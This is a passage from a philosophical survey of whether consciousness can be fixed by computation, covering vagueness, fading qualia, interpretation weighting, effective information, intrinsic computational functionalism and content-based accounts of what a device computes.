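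Papineau's view is also awkward for computational functionalists, because if it is indeterminate whether "conscious" refers to a computational structure or to the physical property that realises it in humans, then it is indeterminate whether computational functionalism is true. Schwitzgebel's view suits them better because it lets them say that consciousness is definitely computational and only its boundary is vague. Schwitzgebel doubts that it is indeterminate what kind of property "conscious" refers to, but he points out that his argument would still work if it were, as long as each candidate property has borderline cases.

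### The cost of sharpness for other theories

The vagueness version of the argument relies on very little that is specific to computation. If we replace "implements $C$" with any complex property that has borderline cases, the same steps lead to a contradiction. So Antony's conditional counts against not only functionalism but also identity theories, on which a conscious state is a complex physical state, and some forms of dualism.

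In his review of Tye for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Papineau extends the point to physicalism in general. Physicalists have proposed that consciousness depends on the frequency of neural oscillations, on loops that feed signals back to earlier stages of processing, or on how much the brain integrates information. All of these come in degrees, and he thinks any exact cut-off would be arbitrary. Geoffrey Hall, who rejects Antony's and Simon's arguments for sharpness, also concludes that consciousness is vague.

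Perkins finds a similar conflict for representationalists, who tie what a perceptual experience is like to the properties that perception attributes to things. Suppose it is vague whether someone's visual system attributes scarlet to a tomato. If representationalism is determinately true, it is also vague whether they have the experience that goes with scarlet. So representationalists can't accept that attribution is vague and still hold that the character of experience is precise. This conflict affects the stronger determinacy premise, about *what* an experience is like, which critics need for most uses of the multiplicity version.

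These results don't show that the determinacy premise is false, since a difficulty shared by many theories is still a difficulty for each of them. Goff would say that they should all be rejected in favor of panpsychism. But a critic can't use the vagueness version to reject computation and then claim, without further argument, that consciousness is a kind of brain activity. It is just as unclear how many neurons have to take part in a pattern of activity as how reliable a circuit has to be.

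Accepting that consciousness can be indeterminate is also easier for some functionalists than for others. Perkins argues that strong versions of dualism can't allow for borderline consciousness, while physicalists have no difficulty with it. If that is right, a functionalist who thinks consciousness just is computation can accept indeterminacy, but a strong dualist who thinks a law of nature links the two can't.

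Biological theories do have an advantage over computational functionalism on the other two versions. A neuron can fire without anyone assigning symbols to its states, and whether it contains carbon doesn't depend on interpretation. A theory that specifies the material, the cells and their arrangement leaves much less room for rival groupings than one that specifies only an abstract pattern of transitions.

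Brian Tomasik, on the website Reducing Suffering, argues that biological theories don't automatically have this advantage. Philosophers often use the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, as an example of a physical state that might be pain. If anything with the structure of C-fibres counts, we could pick out that structure in almost any lump of matter, much as a sculptor finds a statue in a block of marble. If the fibres must also contain the right elements, we could still find them in muscle by reinterpreting where its atoms are. To exclude such readings, the theory has to require the right elements in the right places, and it may then exclude creatures that do feel pain. So a biological theory can escape the multiplicity and observer versions of the argument only by making consciousness depend on the physical details that functionalists wanted to leave out.

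### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalists who accept borderline consciousness weaken one of their own main arguments, Chalmers's *fading qualia* argument. In it, Dave is watching a loud and colourful basketball game. His neurons are replaced one at a time with silicon chips that do the same jobs, until the result is Robot, which has Dave's causal organisation but no living tissue. Suppose Robot isn't conscious. Then Dave's vivid experience either vanishes at a single replacement or fades gradually. Chalmers finds the first implausible because it would require an arbitrary break in the laws of nature. If the experience fades, someone in the middle of the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees only murky colours and hears a distant rumble, yet sincerely says that everything is bright and loud. Chalmers thinks a rational being couldn't be so wrong about its own experience, and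 concludes that Robot is conscious.

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, describes a third possibility. Perhaps it becomes indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, but it remains determinate that he has no other experience, so he has no faded experience to be wrong about.

This fits a biological theory on which an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain. The pattern stays the same throughout the series because the chips do what the neurons did. But it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 40 admissible ways to make "brain" precise, which require at least 31%, 32% and so on up to 70% of the original neurons. On a supervaluationist theory that allows degrees of truth, the results are as follows:

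| Original neurons left | Ways of making "brain" precise on which the vivid experience remains | Is there an experience? |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40 of 40 | Yes |
| 60% | 30 of 40 | Indeterminate |
| 50% | 20 of 40 | Indeterminate |
| 40% | 10 of 40 | Indeterminate |
| 25% | 0 of 40 | No |

The claim "the experience is present at 60% and absent at 59%" holds on only one of the 40, so it isn't true, and neither is the same claim about any other step. In that sense the experience never suddenly disappears. But a supervaluationist does have to accept that it disappears at *some* step, because that claim holds on all 40.

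Mogensen contrasts this with Bostrom's suggestion that Joe has less experience of the same quality. If the quality stays the same until the quantity reaches zero, a vivid experience still disappears suddenly, and Bostrom doesn't challenge Chalmers's reasons for ruling that out.

*How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, an earlier working paper (Mogensen, 2024), also defends sudden disappearance, which is an option for readers who don't accept indeterminacy. Someone could write "Kim is wearing brightly coloured yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time. The writing would get fainter, but it would still describe bright yellow socks until there was no sentence left on the page. An experience could likewise present the game as bright and loud for as long as the brain activity carrying it remained, however degraded. The same could be true of the worn circuit and its crowded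 street, so functionalists who want to keep a sharp boundary can also use this comparison.

The order of replacement raises a problem. Suppose we first replace every neuron that carries visual information and leave the others alone. We might expect Joe to lose his sight and keep his hearing, while still insisting that he can see. Chalmers finds this sort of error incredible. Mogensen replies with *neural holism*, the claim that parts of the brain's activity produce experiences only as parts of a unified pattern. If so, replacing the visual neurons makes it less clear whether the whole pattern still counts as brain activity, but it doesn't make Joe blind while leaving his hearing intact.

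In the working paper, Mogensen says the response's greatest weakness is that it relies on this assumption. A functionalist who rejects neural holism can accept borderline consciousness and still use Chalmers's argument in the visual case. It would then matter how bad Joe's error is. People with Anton syndrome are blind because of damage to the visual cortex but insist that they can see, so some errors of this kind happen.

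Functionalists who say that a worn circuit is a borderline case of consciousness can't object to Mogensen by denying that there are borderline cases. Functionalism could be true even if the fading qualia argument fails, but they need other reasons for thinking that silicon would support consciousness as well as neurons do.

### Weighting the interpretations

Tomasik gives up much more than the determinacy premise. He thinks we attribute consciousness to physical systems, just as we call some arrangements of wood "tables", and that it isn't a further feature that those systems have or lack. He also thinks there is no fact about which computation a system implements, so he proposes using every interpretation at once and giving more weight to the better ones.

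Let $c(p,i)$ be the computation that a physical system $p$ performs under interpretation $i$. Let $V$ be the moral value of a computation, with negative values for suffering, and let $w(p,i)$ be the weight of the interpretation. Then

$$\text{value of } p=\sum_i V(c(p,i))\,w(p,i), \qquad \sum_i w(p,i)=1.$$

Simpler interpretations get more weight. One measure of an interpretation's complexity is the length $K$ of the shortest program that translates a description of the physical states into the computational states, and the weight could be proportional to $2^{-K}$. Suppose a system has only two interpretations, one of 10 bits with a value of −90 and one of 13 bits with a value of 0. The first gets eight times as much weight as the second, so the system's value is $\tfrac{8}{9}\times(-90)=-80$.

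Tomasik also wants to give more weight to interpretations that would still work in slightly different conditions or with different inputs. On this approach, Putnam's mapping of a rock onto a complicated automaton is allowed but gets very little weight, because nearly all the complexity is in the mapping. Counterfactuals can affect the weight without being required. This weakens Maudlin and Bishop's objection that removing unused machinery shouldn't end an experience, since removing it would only lower the weight a little.

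The weights don't always favour the interpretation we want. Tomasik notes that very simple computations have very simple mappings and occur everywhere in physics, so they might dominate the moral total even if each has almost no value. He also considers treating the weights as probabilities, as if we were inferring which computation had produced the physical system. After enough observation, the best interpretation might then be the laws of physics, which would leave out the higher-level computations that functionalists care about. How simple a mapping is also depends on the language in which we write the translating program. And for the gate that computes either AND or OR, the two labellings seem equally simple and robust, so weighting gives us no reason to prefer either.

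The formula is meant to guide moral decisions, and it may be reasonable to average moral values when we are unsure how to describe a system. It is less clear what an average would mean for experience. If two equally good interpretations of a brain correspond to seeing red and seeing green, the person doesn't see half of each. Tomasik suggests that we could label a system with whichever emotion scores highest overall, but he regards the label as our choice. He can accept this because he denies that there is a deeper fact about what anyone feels. Functionalists who believe there is such a fact can use his weights as evidence about which computation matters, but the weights can't make one computation the source of someone's pain.

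### People who are wide awake

Schwitzgebel and Papineau both treat ordinary waking people as clearly conscious. Accepting borderline cases of consciousness is therefore a good reply to the vagueness version of the argument, as long as healthy brains clearly implement the right computation.

The multiplicity version would affect ordinary experiences as well as borderline ones. If a brain had two equally good groupings, one that went with seeing red and one that went with seeing green, it would probably have them when fully awake as well as on the verge of sleep. A functionalist who accepted indeterminacy here, and allowed only one computation to count, would have to say that there is no fact about which colour a person sees while looking at a tomato in good light. Schwitzgebel suggests that we don't notice borderline experiences because they may be rare, non-human or difficult to introspect.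 None of this is true of looking at a tomato, which we can do for as long as we like. Papineau's explanation doesn't help either, because the properties he discusses always go together in humans, whereas these two computations would correspond to different colour experiences in the same human.

Nor does accepting borderline cases answer the observer version, which would make even a clear case of severe pain depend on interpretation.

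Multiplicity in ordinary people is harmless if all the candidate computations go with the same experience, and nobody has shown that a whole human brain has rival groupings that go with different ones. But we can describe any brain in more or less detail, and each level of detail gives a different computation. A description in terms of whole brain regions may not go with the same experience as one in terms of single neurons. If it doesn't, we can't decide which description to use just by accepting that consciousness has borderline cases.

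## Fixing the computation by causal structure and grain

A functionalist can accept that a brain implements one computation when described region by region and another when described neuron by neuron, and say that only one of these computations matters for experience. On this view, both of the argument's premises are true, but consciousness consists in implementing one *privileged computation*, and the system's own causal organisation determines which computation that is.

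This strategy answers the multiplicity version only if the causal organisation determines exactly one computation. Two circuits described earlier test this condition. One is the ordinary gate that computes AND if high voltage means 1 and OR if high voltage means 0. The other has three voltage bands and computes XOR if we group middle with low and OR if we group middle with high.

### Organisation at a fine enough grain

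According to Chalmers's principle of *organizational invariance*, any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. The grain must be fine enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave. In his thought experiment about Dave, whose neurons are replaced one at a time with silicon chips, the grain is the single neuron.

Relabelling the ordinary gate's voltages doesn't change how they depend on one another, so "AND" and "OR" name the same organisation. For the three-band device, the natural choice is the full three-valued table, because we can derive both two-valued tables from it but can't recover it from either.

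However, the principle is only a way to compare systems, and doesn't select a grain. Two brains that match molecule by molecule also match neuron by neuron. So if matching neurons guarantee matching experiences, matching molecules do too, and matching brain regions might as well. We could define the privileged grain as the coarsest one for which the principle holds. But then we would be using facts about experience to identify the computation, when functionalists wanted to use the computation to explain experience.

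### What the mechanism distinguishes

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini holds that a computing system is a mechanism that processes states according to rules that depend only on differences between the states, not on what they are made of. On his account, although the labels 0 and 1 are arbitrary, the way physical states are grouped under them isn't if it reflects how the mechanism responds to those states. For example, the ordinary gate responds the same way to every input between 0.2 and 0.7 volts, so those voltages all count as the same digit.

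According to Papayannopoulos and colleagues, Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo, who work in the same tradition, would say that a three-band device computes its basic three-valued function, whatever simpler tables we can derive from it. They accept that a gate is neither an AND gate nor an OR gate until its states represent something, but they deny that the difference between AND and OR is a difference in what the gate computes.

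This gives one answer for each circuit. It is less helpful for the device whose output voltage is the product of its input voltages, because that device responds to every small difference in its inputs. If we may never merge states that a mechanism responds to differently, the device's basic computation is as detailed as its physics. The same could be true of brains, since neurons can respond to small differences in voltage and timing. Few other systems would then share a brain's computation.

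Piccinini avoids this by letting the device's immediate surroundings help determine what it computes. If the next component responds only to high voltages, the three-band device works as an XOR gate in that circuit. But the device could also feed a second component that responds to any voltage above the low band, and for that component it would work as an OR gate.

### Two conditions and three choices

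In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Shuqin Ma and Ryota Kanai set two conditions that a computational property must meet to matter for consciousness. First, the system must have the property whatever we name its variables. They compare such a property to the angles of a triangle, which stay the same if we swap or rotate the axes it is drawn on. Being an AND gate fails this condition, because swapping which voltage we call 0 and which we call 1 turns AND into OR. But the gate outputs one of its two voltages only when both inputs have that voltage, and this property meets the condition.

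The second condition requires that the variables constrain one another, and that setting one to a new value and letting the system run has characteristic effects. A bimetallic strip bends reliably when heated, but it fails because a simple description of it has only one variable. A table that lists the right output for every input fails too. A *Hopfield network*, whose units pull one another towards stored patterns, passes. If we flip one of its units, the others either restore the pattern or settle into a different one. Ma and Kanai don't conclude that the network is conscious, because they intend their conditions to be necessary, not sufficient. A single gate would fail, since its output has no effect on its inputs, but it could be part of a larger circuit that passes.

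They also separate three choices that we make in describing what a system computes:

- *labels*: which symbol each state stands for
- *partition*: where the system ends, which variables describe it, and which interventions we consider
- *grain*: how finely we distinguish the system's states

Labels are arbitrary and can't matter for consciousness. Scientific theory guides the partition. Given a partition and a criterion for choosing a grain, the system's transitions are supposed to determine which grain is right.

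Lerchner thinks that only an experiencing agent can divide a continuous process into computational states. Ma and Kanai reply that a choice of partition or grain, unlike a choice of labels, can be wrong about the system, because we can use it to predict the effects of interventions. If we group low with high in the three-band device, we predict that changing an input from low to high never moves the output between groups. But when the other input is high, this change moves the output from high to middle.

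The other two groupings' predictions, however, are all true. Swapping low for middle never changes whether the output is high, as the XOR grouping predicts. Swapping middle for high never changes whether the output is low, as the OR grouping predicts. Both groupings are true, so experiments that can rule out a false grouping give no reason to choose one of these over the other.

### Recurrent and unfolded systems

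A second paper from June 2026 by the same two people makes the idea more precise. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, start from *canonical functionalism*, their earlier attempt to define a system's states without labels. We first fix what counts as an input and an output. Two internal states $x$ and $y$ are then the same functional state if no future inputs would reveal a difference between them:

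$$x \sim y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad b_x(w)=b_y(w)\ \text{ for every input sequence } w.$$

Here $b_x(w)$ is the output of a system that starts in $x$ and receives the inputs $w$. If we merge all equivalent states, we get a single machine.

We can apply the same test to the three-band device by merging two input voltages if swapping one for the other never changes the output. The result depends on how we read the output. If we read all three bands, no voltages from different bands merge. If we check only whether the output is high, low merges with middle and we get XOR. If we check only whether it is low, middle merges with high and we get OR. So canonical functionalism determines how to group voltages inside the device only after we have chosen how to group its output voltages.

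Kanai and Ma raise a different problem, which is that canonical functionalism ignores how a system produces its outputs. Their example has two binary variables, $x$ and $y$, an input $u$, and an output equal to $x$. At every step, $x$ takes $y$'s old value, and $y$ becomes the XOR of $x$'s old value and the input:

$$(x,\,y) \to (y,\; x \text{ XOR } u).$$

A *recurrent* circuit keeps $x$ and $y$ in two registers and overwrites them at every step. An *unfolded* circuit has a separate pair of nodes for each step, and its signals travel only forwards. The two circuits give the same outputs for as many steps as the unfolded one has pairs of nodes, and a table of the correct outputs would give them too. Canonical functionalism therefore treats all three as the same machine. This is awkward for anyone who thinks consciousness requires feedback, because only the recurrent circuit has any.

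The circuits do respond differently if we interfere with their internal parts. Suppose both variables start at 0 and the input stays at 0:

| Intervention | Output at step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, either circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recurrent: hold the $y$ register at 1 from step 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unfolded: hold the step-1 $y$ node at 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

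We would have to hold a different node at every step to get the second row from the unfolded circuit, because no single node plays the role of $y$ throughout. Kanai and Ma therefore include internal interventions and measurements in their definition of a state. By this definition, the recurrent and unfolded circuits count as different, but Kanai and Ma leave open whether the difference matters for consciousness.

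Kanai and Ma use the same example to answer Maudlin's argument about Olympia, whose spare machinery never moves on the original run. The recurrent circuit reads and writes its $y$ register at every step, so the part we interfere with also helps produce the actual run. They count only counterfactuals that depend on active parts like this, which excludes Olympia's spare machinery. But a part of the brain can be active on one occasion and idle on another, so they would need to explain over what period a part has to be active. Otherwise, a brain's causal structure would change whenever it stopped using a connection.

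Kanai and Ma's definition doesn't settle the grain either. It requires that a system's current group, together with its inputs and any interventions, determine which group it enters next. The XOR grouping, the OR grouping and the three-band description all meet this requirement. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that a system can have several acceptable groupings and leave the choice between grains open.

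### Choosing the grain with the highest score

One way to get a single answer is to score every grouping and choose the highest. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, uses a score called *effective information*. We set the system to each of its $n$ states equally often and see what it does next. Effective information is the average number of bits that the starting state gives us about the next state:

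$$EI=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{KL}\big(P_i \,\|\, \bar P\big).$$

$P_i$ gives the probabilities of the next states after we set the system to state $i$, and $\bar P$ is the average of these distributions over all starting states. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far $P_i$ is from $\bar P$. The score is high if each state reliably leads to a different successor, and low if transitions are random or many states lead to the same successor.

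Hoel gives an example with eight states. From each of the first seven, the system moves at random to one of those seven, with probability 1/7 for each. From the eighth, it always stays put. Averaged over all eight starting states, every next state has probability 1/8. Setting the system to the eighth state raises that state's probability from 1/8 to 1, which is worth $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Setting it to any of the others only rules out the eighth, which is worth $\log_2(8/7)\approx 0.19$ bits. The average is

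$$EI \approx \frac{7\times 0.19+3}{8}\approx 0.54 \text{ bits}.$$

(Hoel's paper gives 0.55.) Merging the first seven states into one leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself, so the current state determines the next. This grouping scores 1 bit, and Hoel reports that no other grouping scores higher. If the highest score picks out the privileged computation, this system's privileged computation is the two-state machine.

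Integrated information theory fixes the grain in a similar way. Under its *exclusion postulate*, a system is conscious only at the grain that maximizes integrated information, the theory's measure of how unified the system's causal structure is. That grain needn't be the finest. According to *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021), integrated information can rise at coarser grains for much the same reason as effective information, because transitions become more reliable and fewer states share a successor.

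Hoel suggests that neuroscientists could measure effective information in larger and larger groups of neurons to find out whether brain circuits work at the level of single neurons or of groups. If that is right, experiments could help decide whether to describe the brain neuron by neuron or region by region.

### Rival scores

The ordinary gate scores 0.81 bits if we try all four combinations of inputs equally often, and the score is the same whether we call it an AND gate or an OR gate. For the three-band device, we can use either the total or Hoel's *effectiveness*, which is the total divided by the number of bits needed to specify the inputs. The table also includes the other three-band device described earlier, which computes AND or OR.

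| Description | XOR/OR device: total | XOR/OR device: effectiveness | AND/OR device: total | AND/OR device: effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bands | 1.39 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Middle grouped with low | 1.00 (XOR) | 0.50 | 0.81 (AND) | 0.41 |
| Middle grouped with high | 0.81 (OR) | 0.41 | 0.81 (OR) | 0.41 |

The three-band description has the highest total for both devices. By effectiveness, XOR scores highest for the first device, while AND and OR tie for highest for the second. Effectiveness seems the better score if we care about reliable transitions, and the total if we care about how much a system can do. Neither consideration shows which score experience would follow.

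The information also depends on how often we try each state. In the eight-state example, the fine-grained trials start from the eighth state one time in eight, but the merged trials start from it half the time. If we keep the original weights, 7/8 for the merged state and 1/8 for the eighth, the merged description also gives 0.54 bits, so the whole gain comes from changing the weights. In general, merging states can't increase the information if the weights stay the same.

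In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) acknowledges criticism of the equal weights but defends using them separately at each grain. Otherwise, he argues, the strength of the connection between a light switch and a bulb would depend on how many atoms they contained. This is a good reason to use equal weights when modelling switches. But nothing sets a living brain to each of its states equally often, and it is unclear why the results of a hypothetical trial that did so should decide what the brain feels.

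Hoel's newer theory is based on how sufficient and how necessary causes are for their effects, and he says it shows gains at coarser grains under a range of weights. But it isn't designed to identify a single best grain. Hoel now thinks that several grains can contribute to a system's causal workings, and he calls exclusion perhaps the most controversial postulate of integrated information theory. A functionalist could still use his methods to pick out one grain, but would need a separate reason to think that only one grain matters for experience.

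The results also depend on the amount of noise at the finest grain. If every microscopic state had exactly one successor and no two states shared one, the finest description would always have the highest total, and no computation at the level of neurons would be privileged. In 2016, Hoel left open whether physics is like this. He added that effective information would still help scientists who couldn't observe or model the microscopic details. That is true, but what a person feels can't depend on what scientists can observe. In 2025, he gave a better reply, that only a model of the whole universe could be free of noise in this way, since outside influences affect any smaller system. But the amount of noise then depends on where we draw the system's boundary.

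### Why ties are unavoidable

Even a functionalist who settles on one score can't dismiss ties as unlikely coincidences, because the determinacy premise covers every possible system, and some of those are bound to have ties.

Suppose we change Hoel's example so that the first seven states follow a fixed cycle, each leading to the next and the seventh leading back to the first. Every state now has its own successor, so the fine-grained description scores 3 bits, while the merged description still scores 1 bit. We can turn the random system into the cyclic one by gradually making each step of the cycle more likely. The merged description scores highest at the start and the fine-grained one at the end. Since the scores change continuously, two groupings must tie for the highest score at some point in between.

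Hoel breaks ties in favour of the grouping that merges the least. This doesn't settle the choice between the AND and OR groupings of the second three-band device, because both have two groups. No other rule based only on causal structure could settle it either, because if we exchange high and low everywhere, the device behaves exactly as before but each grouping turns into the other.

The two groupings have the same pattern of transitions, so a functionalist can reply that the choice between them doesn't matter. But they can place the device in different states of that pattern. When both inputs are high, the AND grouping puts each input in the group with one band, while the OR grouping puts each in the group with two. If a larger system of this kind were conscious and its experience depended on its current state, a tie between groupings could leave it indeterminate what the experience was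 like.

Kanai and Ma don't need to break ties, because they don't assume exclusion. They allow that a system might be conscious at more than one grain at once. This is a version of the many-minds reply, so it needs a rule for counting minds.

### Partitions chosen by theory

Before we can score any grouping, we need to know where the system ends and which variables describe it. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai acknowledge that the system doesn't settle these choices by itself, but they argue that evidence can still inform them. For example, some theories locate the structure that matters for consciousness in the back of the brain and others in the front, and these theories predict different results when experimenters intervene. Ma and Kanai admit that the choice of variables is harder to test, such as whether to use single neurons or populations, or firing rates or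 membrane potentials.

Evidence can count against a partition. But if a theory based on firing rates and one based on membrane potentials both fitted everything people report about their experience, the two might disagree only about systems whose reports we had no independent reason to trust. Papineau's physical and structural properties raise a similar problem, because they always occur together in humans.

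Kanai and Ma's second paper contains a reply to this worry. They hold that a theory helps us find a system's intrinsic structure but doesn't make that structure intrinsic. If so, there could be a right partition even if we never identified it. But the functionalist would still have to explain what makes that partition right, since several partitions can meet Kanai and Ma's conditions for being intrinsic.

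### Thresholds that no grain removes

Even if we knew how to choose the grain, the vagueness version of the argument would remain. Suppose a gate's outputs become less reliable while we keep describing it in the same way. An AND gate with no errors has 0.81 bits of effective information. With a 10% error rate it has about 0.41 bits, with a 40% error rate about 0.02, and with a 50% error rate 0. Effective information falls smoothly as errors increase, and no point in the decline marks the minimum needed for consciousness.

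Percy argues that if consciousness faded along a smooth scale like this, some dim consciousness would be present almost everywhere. To avoid this result, theorists need something like a phase transition, as when water freezes, and they have to explain why the transition would produce a point of view. For the functionalist considered here, it would also have to be perfectly sharp.

Kanai and Ma face a related difficulty because no artificial system will match a brain exactly, so they allow approximate matches. Let $d_K$ be the difference between two systems' causal structures and $d_Q$ the difference between them in some property related to consciousness. They assume that, within a suitable class of systems, there is a constant $L$ such that

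$$d_Q \le L\, d_K.$$

This is reasonable for a property that comes in degrees, such as the intensity of a pain. But suppose the property is whether a system is conscious, so that $d_Q$ is 0 if two systems match and 1 if they don't. Any two systems whose structures differ by less than $1/L$ must then match. If we make a conscious machine's gates less reliable in steps smaller than $1/L$, every machine in the series has to be conscious, including the last one, whose gates produce random outputs.

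A functionalist who doesn't accept this can give up the assumption for such a series. But if it is determinate whether each machine is conscious, consciousness must disappear at some step, however small we make the steps. Choosing a grain doesn't explain why it disappears there.

### The same computation on different hardware

Choosing one grain by its score also weakens substrate neutrality. The random and cyclic eight-state systems both implement the two-state machine in which each state leads to itself. Effective information privileges this computation in the random system but not in the cyclic one. So two systems could implement the same computation while only one of them is conscious because of it. Making a computer's parts more reliable might give a finer grain the highest score and so end an experience, even though the program runs exactly as before.

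Supporters of integrated information theory already accept results of this kind. Kanai and Ma cite an argument by Graham Findlay and colleagues that a computer could simulate another system perfectly without having its experiences, because the computer's hardware has a different causal structure. Kanai and Ma object that this analysis treats pieces of hardware as the relevant units, when combinations of those pieces might better capture the system's own organisation. Without exclusion, a simulated brain could also be conscious at its own coarse grain, whatever the hardware does at a finer one. This preserves substrate neutrality, but only by allowing more than one computation to count.

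Bishop and Nasuto, in *From Maps to Metabolism*, object to intrinsic computational functionalism for a different reason. They agree with Kanai that a system's causal organisation doesn't depend on an observer, but they think a conscious system also needs a metabolism that maintains it and gives it a stake in its own future. Their agreement with Kanai is an important concession about the observer version of the argument, because if they are right about causal organisation, a functionalist can appeal to something that doesn't depend on an observer. The remaining dispute is whether causal organisation is enough for consciousness.

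Ma and Kanai accept that their view may not count as computational functionalism for readers who use "computation" only for symbols that someone interprets. This disagreement is mostly about a word, since Chalmers also defines implementation in causal terms. Functionalists can also disagree about the right level of organisation. Chandaria and colleagues distinguish at least five varieties of functionalism, each treating a different level as critical for consciousness.

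Requiring the highest score is a larger change. The sufficiency claim was that any system implementing the right computation is conscious. Under this requirement, no other grain of the system can score higher than the computation's grain, and whether one does depends on causal structure that the computation leaves out. A silicon machine could still be conscious if it had the right structure at all the competing grains. But running the right program on an ordinary computer would no longer be enough, so the result is better described as a theory about causal structure than as computational functionalism.

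## Fixing the computation by content, environment or physical type

When a device's causal structure fits two groupings equally well, a functionalist who wants one privileged computation needs something beyond that structure to choose between them. This could be what the device's states represent, how the device connects to its surroundings, or what natural selection shaped it to do. A more radical option is to identify an experience with a certain physical state of the brain, and to use that state to pick out the computation that matters.

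### What the states represent

According to the *semantic view*, what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. The ordinary two-band gate then computes AND if high voltage represents "true", and OR if low voltage does. Sprevak defends this view in *Computation, individuation, and the received view on representation* (2010), arguing that computation must involve representational content, though the content can be of any type. Dewhurst explains that Sprevak means only a basic kind of "aboutness" and wants to avoid any kind that might require a thinking agent.

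Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, argues for the view from devices with three voltage bands. Suppose a factory makes a batch of sensors that all do their job by computing AND. If we later found that some of them also implemented OR, we would still say they all computed the same thing. Something outside the sensors must therefore make AND the relevant function, because the internal workings of some of them fit both functions equally well.

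Shagrir argues that the content of a system's states determines which computation it performs. If a sensor's low and middle voltages both represent apples and its high voltage represents oranges, we should group middle with low. If we move the sensor to a place where middle voltage represents oranges, we should group middle with high, even though nothing inside the sensor has changed. The computation would be the same if the voltages represented green and red instead, as long as the same voltages shared a content.

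Shagrir applies this only to computation. He thinks a device *implements* both automata whatever its states represent. He points out that a defender of the sufficiency claim could therefore say that implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind. But content would then no longer help with the multiplicity version of the argument, since the device still implements both automata.

### Two sensors and an arm

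Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* argues that content fixes the computation, in reply to Frances Egan, who thinks that computational theories describe real causal structures and that content is a "gloss" we add to them. His example is a gate whose output is high if at least one input is high. Its inputs come from two pressure sensors, on the left and right of an arm's grasping surface, and its output controls the arm. In the first setting, pressure produces high voltage and the arm moves when the output is high. In the second, pressure produces low voltage and the arm moves when the output is low.

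| Pressure | First setting: inputs → output | Arm | Second setting: inputs → output | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | low, low → low | Still | high, high → high | Still |
| One side | high, low → high | Moves | low, high → high | Still |
| Both sides | high, high → high | Moves | low, low → low | Moves |

The gate is the same in both arms, yet we naturally explain the first arm's movements by saying that the gate computes OR, and the second arm's by saying that it computes AND. Shagrir concludes that something outside the gate settles which function it computes, and that the simplest candidate is what its voltages represent.

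Egan replies in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the outside facts are causal, not semantic. How the gate responds to given voltages depends on its internal organisation, and which voltages it receives depends on the sensors. Once we have specified these things, she thinks, no indeterminacy remains for content to resolve. We may describe the voltages as representing pressure, but this doesn't explain why the arm moves.

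In this example, Egan's reply is enough for a computational functionalist. If we count the sensors and the arm as parts of the system, the two systems have different causal structures, because pressure on one side moves the arm in only one of them. If we count only the gate, the two systems have the same causal structure, labelled in two ways. Either way, we can describe the structure without deciding what the voltages mean.

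The reply doesn't help with grouping, because two groupings can fit a complete list of the voltages that go into and come out of a three-band device. Shagrir also objects that if AND and OR are only labels for the same structure, then Egan must treat the mathematical function as a gloss too, although she wants it to be part of the computational theory. That is a problem for her account of cognitive science, but not for a functionalist who thinks experience depends only on the structure.

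Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, argue that because one physical state can realise several formalisms, content can be causally relevant even if computation itself is insensitive to content. If they are right, content helps to explain behaviour, but a further argument would be needed to show that content also determines which of a brain's computations is felt.

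### Surroundings and biological function

Piccinini holds that a device's immediate surroundings can determine what it computes. If an arm moves only when the output of a three-band device is high, we should group middle outputs with low ones.

Shagrir replies that movements need grouping too. Suppose high output produces a large movement, middle output a medium one and low output none. If medium movements count as movements, we should group middle output with high output. Otherwise, we should group it with low output. We could look to the environment and say that a movement counts if it reaches an apple. But if large movements reach all the apples and medium ones reach only the small apples, we have to group the apples as well.

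Even when the surroundings do favour one grouping, content may favour another. In one of Shagrir's cases, a device that computes AND or OR both sorts fruit and controls an arm:

| Output | What it represents | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| High | Orange | Moves |
| Middle | Orange | Still |
| Low | Apple | Still |

We have to group middle with high to get OR, which explains how the device sorts fruit, but we have to group middle with low to get AND, which explains the arm. Shagrir thinks content should determine which computation the device performs, because scientists use computational theories to explain tasks such as detecting the edges of objects, which they describe in terms of content.

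Scientists can reasonably choose an explanation this way, using OR to explain one task and AND to explain another. But a functionalist who allows only one computation to count needs a single answer that doesn't depend on what anyone is trying to explain. If the device were part of a conscious brain, the fact that OR explains how it sorts fruit would not show that OR determines the experience.

Other philosophers use biological function to fix the computation. The heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping noise, because hearts spread through past populations by pumping blood. Suppose an animal has a three-band circuit because the circuit helped its ancestors survive by grabbing fruit, and only the high output produced a reach long enough to get any. This history supports grouping middle with low. But if the middle output produced a reach that got some of the smaller fruit,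 selection acted on the differences among all three outputs, and the history no longer supports either two-way grouping.

The vagueness version of the argument also applies if history fixes a circuit's function. A new use for a circuit spreads through a population over many generations, and there is probably no exact generation in which that use becomes the circuit's function. If an experience depended on that function, it would probably be indeterminate whether some animals had the experience.

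### Identical brains in different surroundings

If surroundings or history determine which computation a system performs, two systems could be identical inside and differ in experience. Suppose two people's brains match neuron for neuron and contain circuits with two good groupings, one for seeing red and one for seeing green. On this theory, if the first person's surroundings fix the red grouping and the second person's fix the green one, the first sees red and the second sees green. If they gradually exchanged surroundings, their experiences might change, but neither would report a change, because their brains would work just as before.

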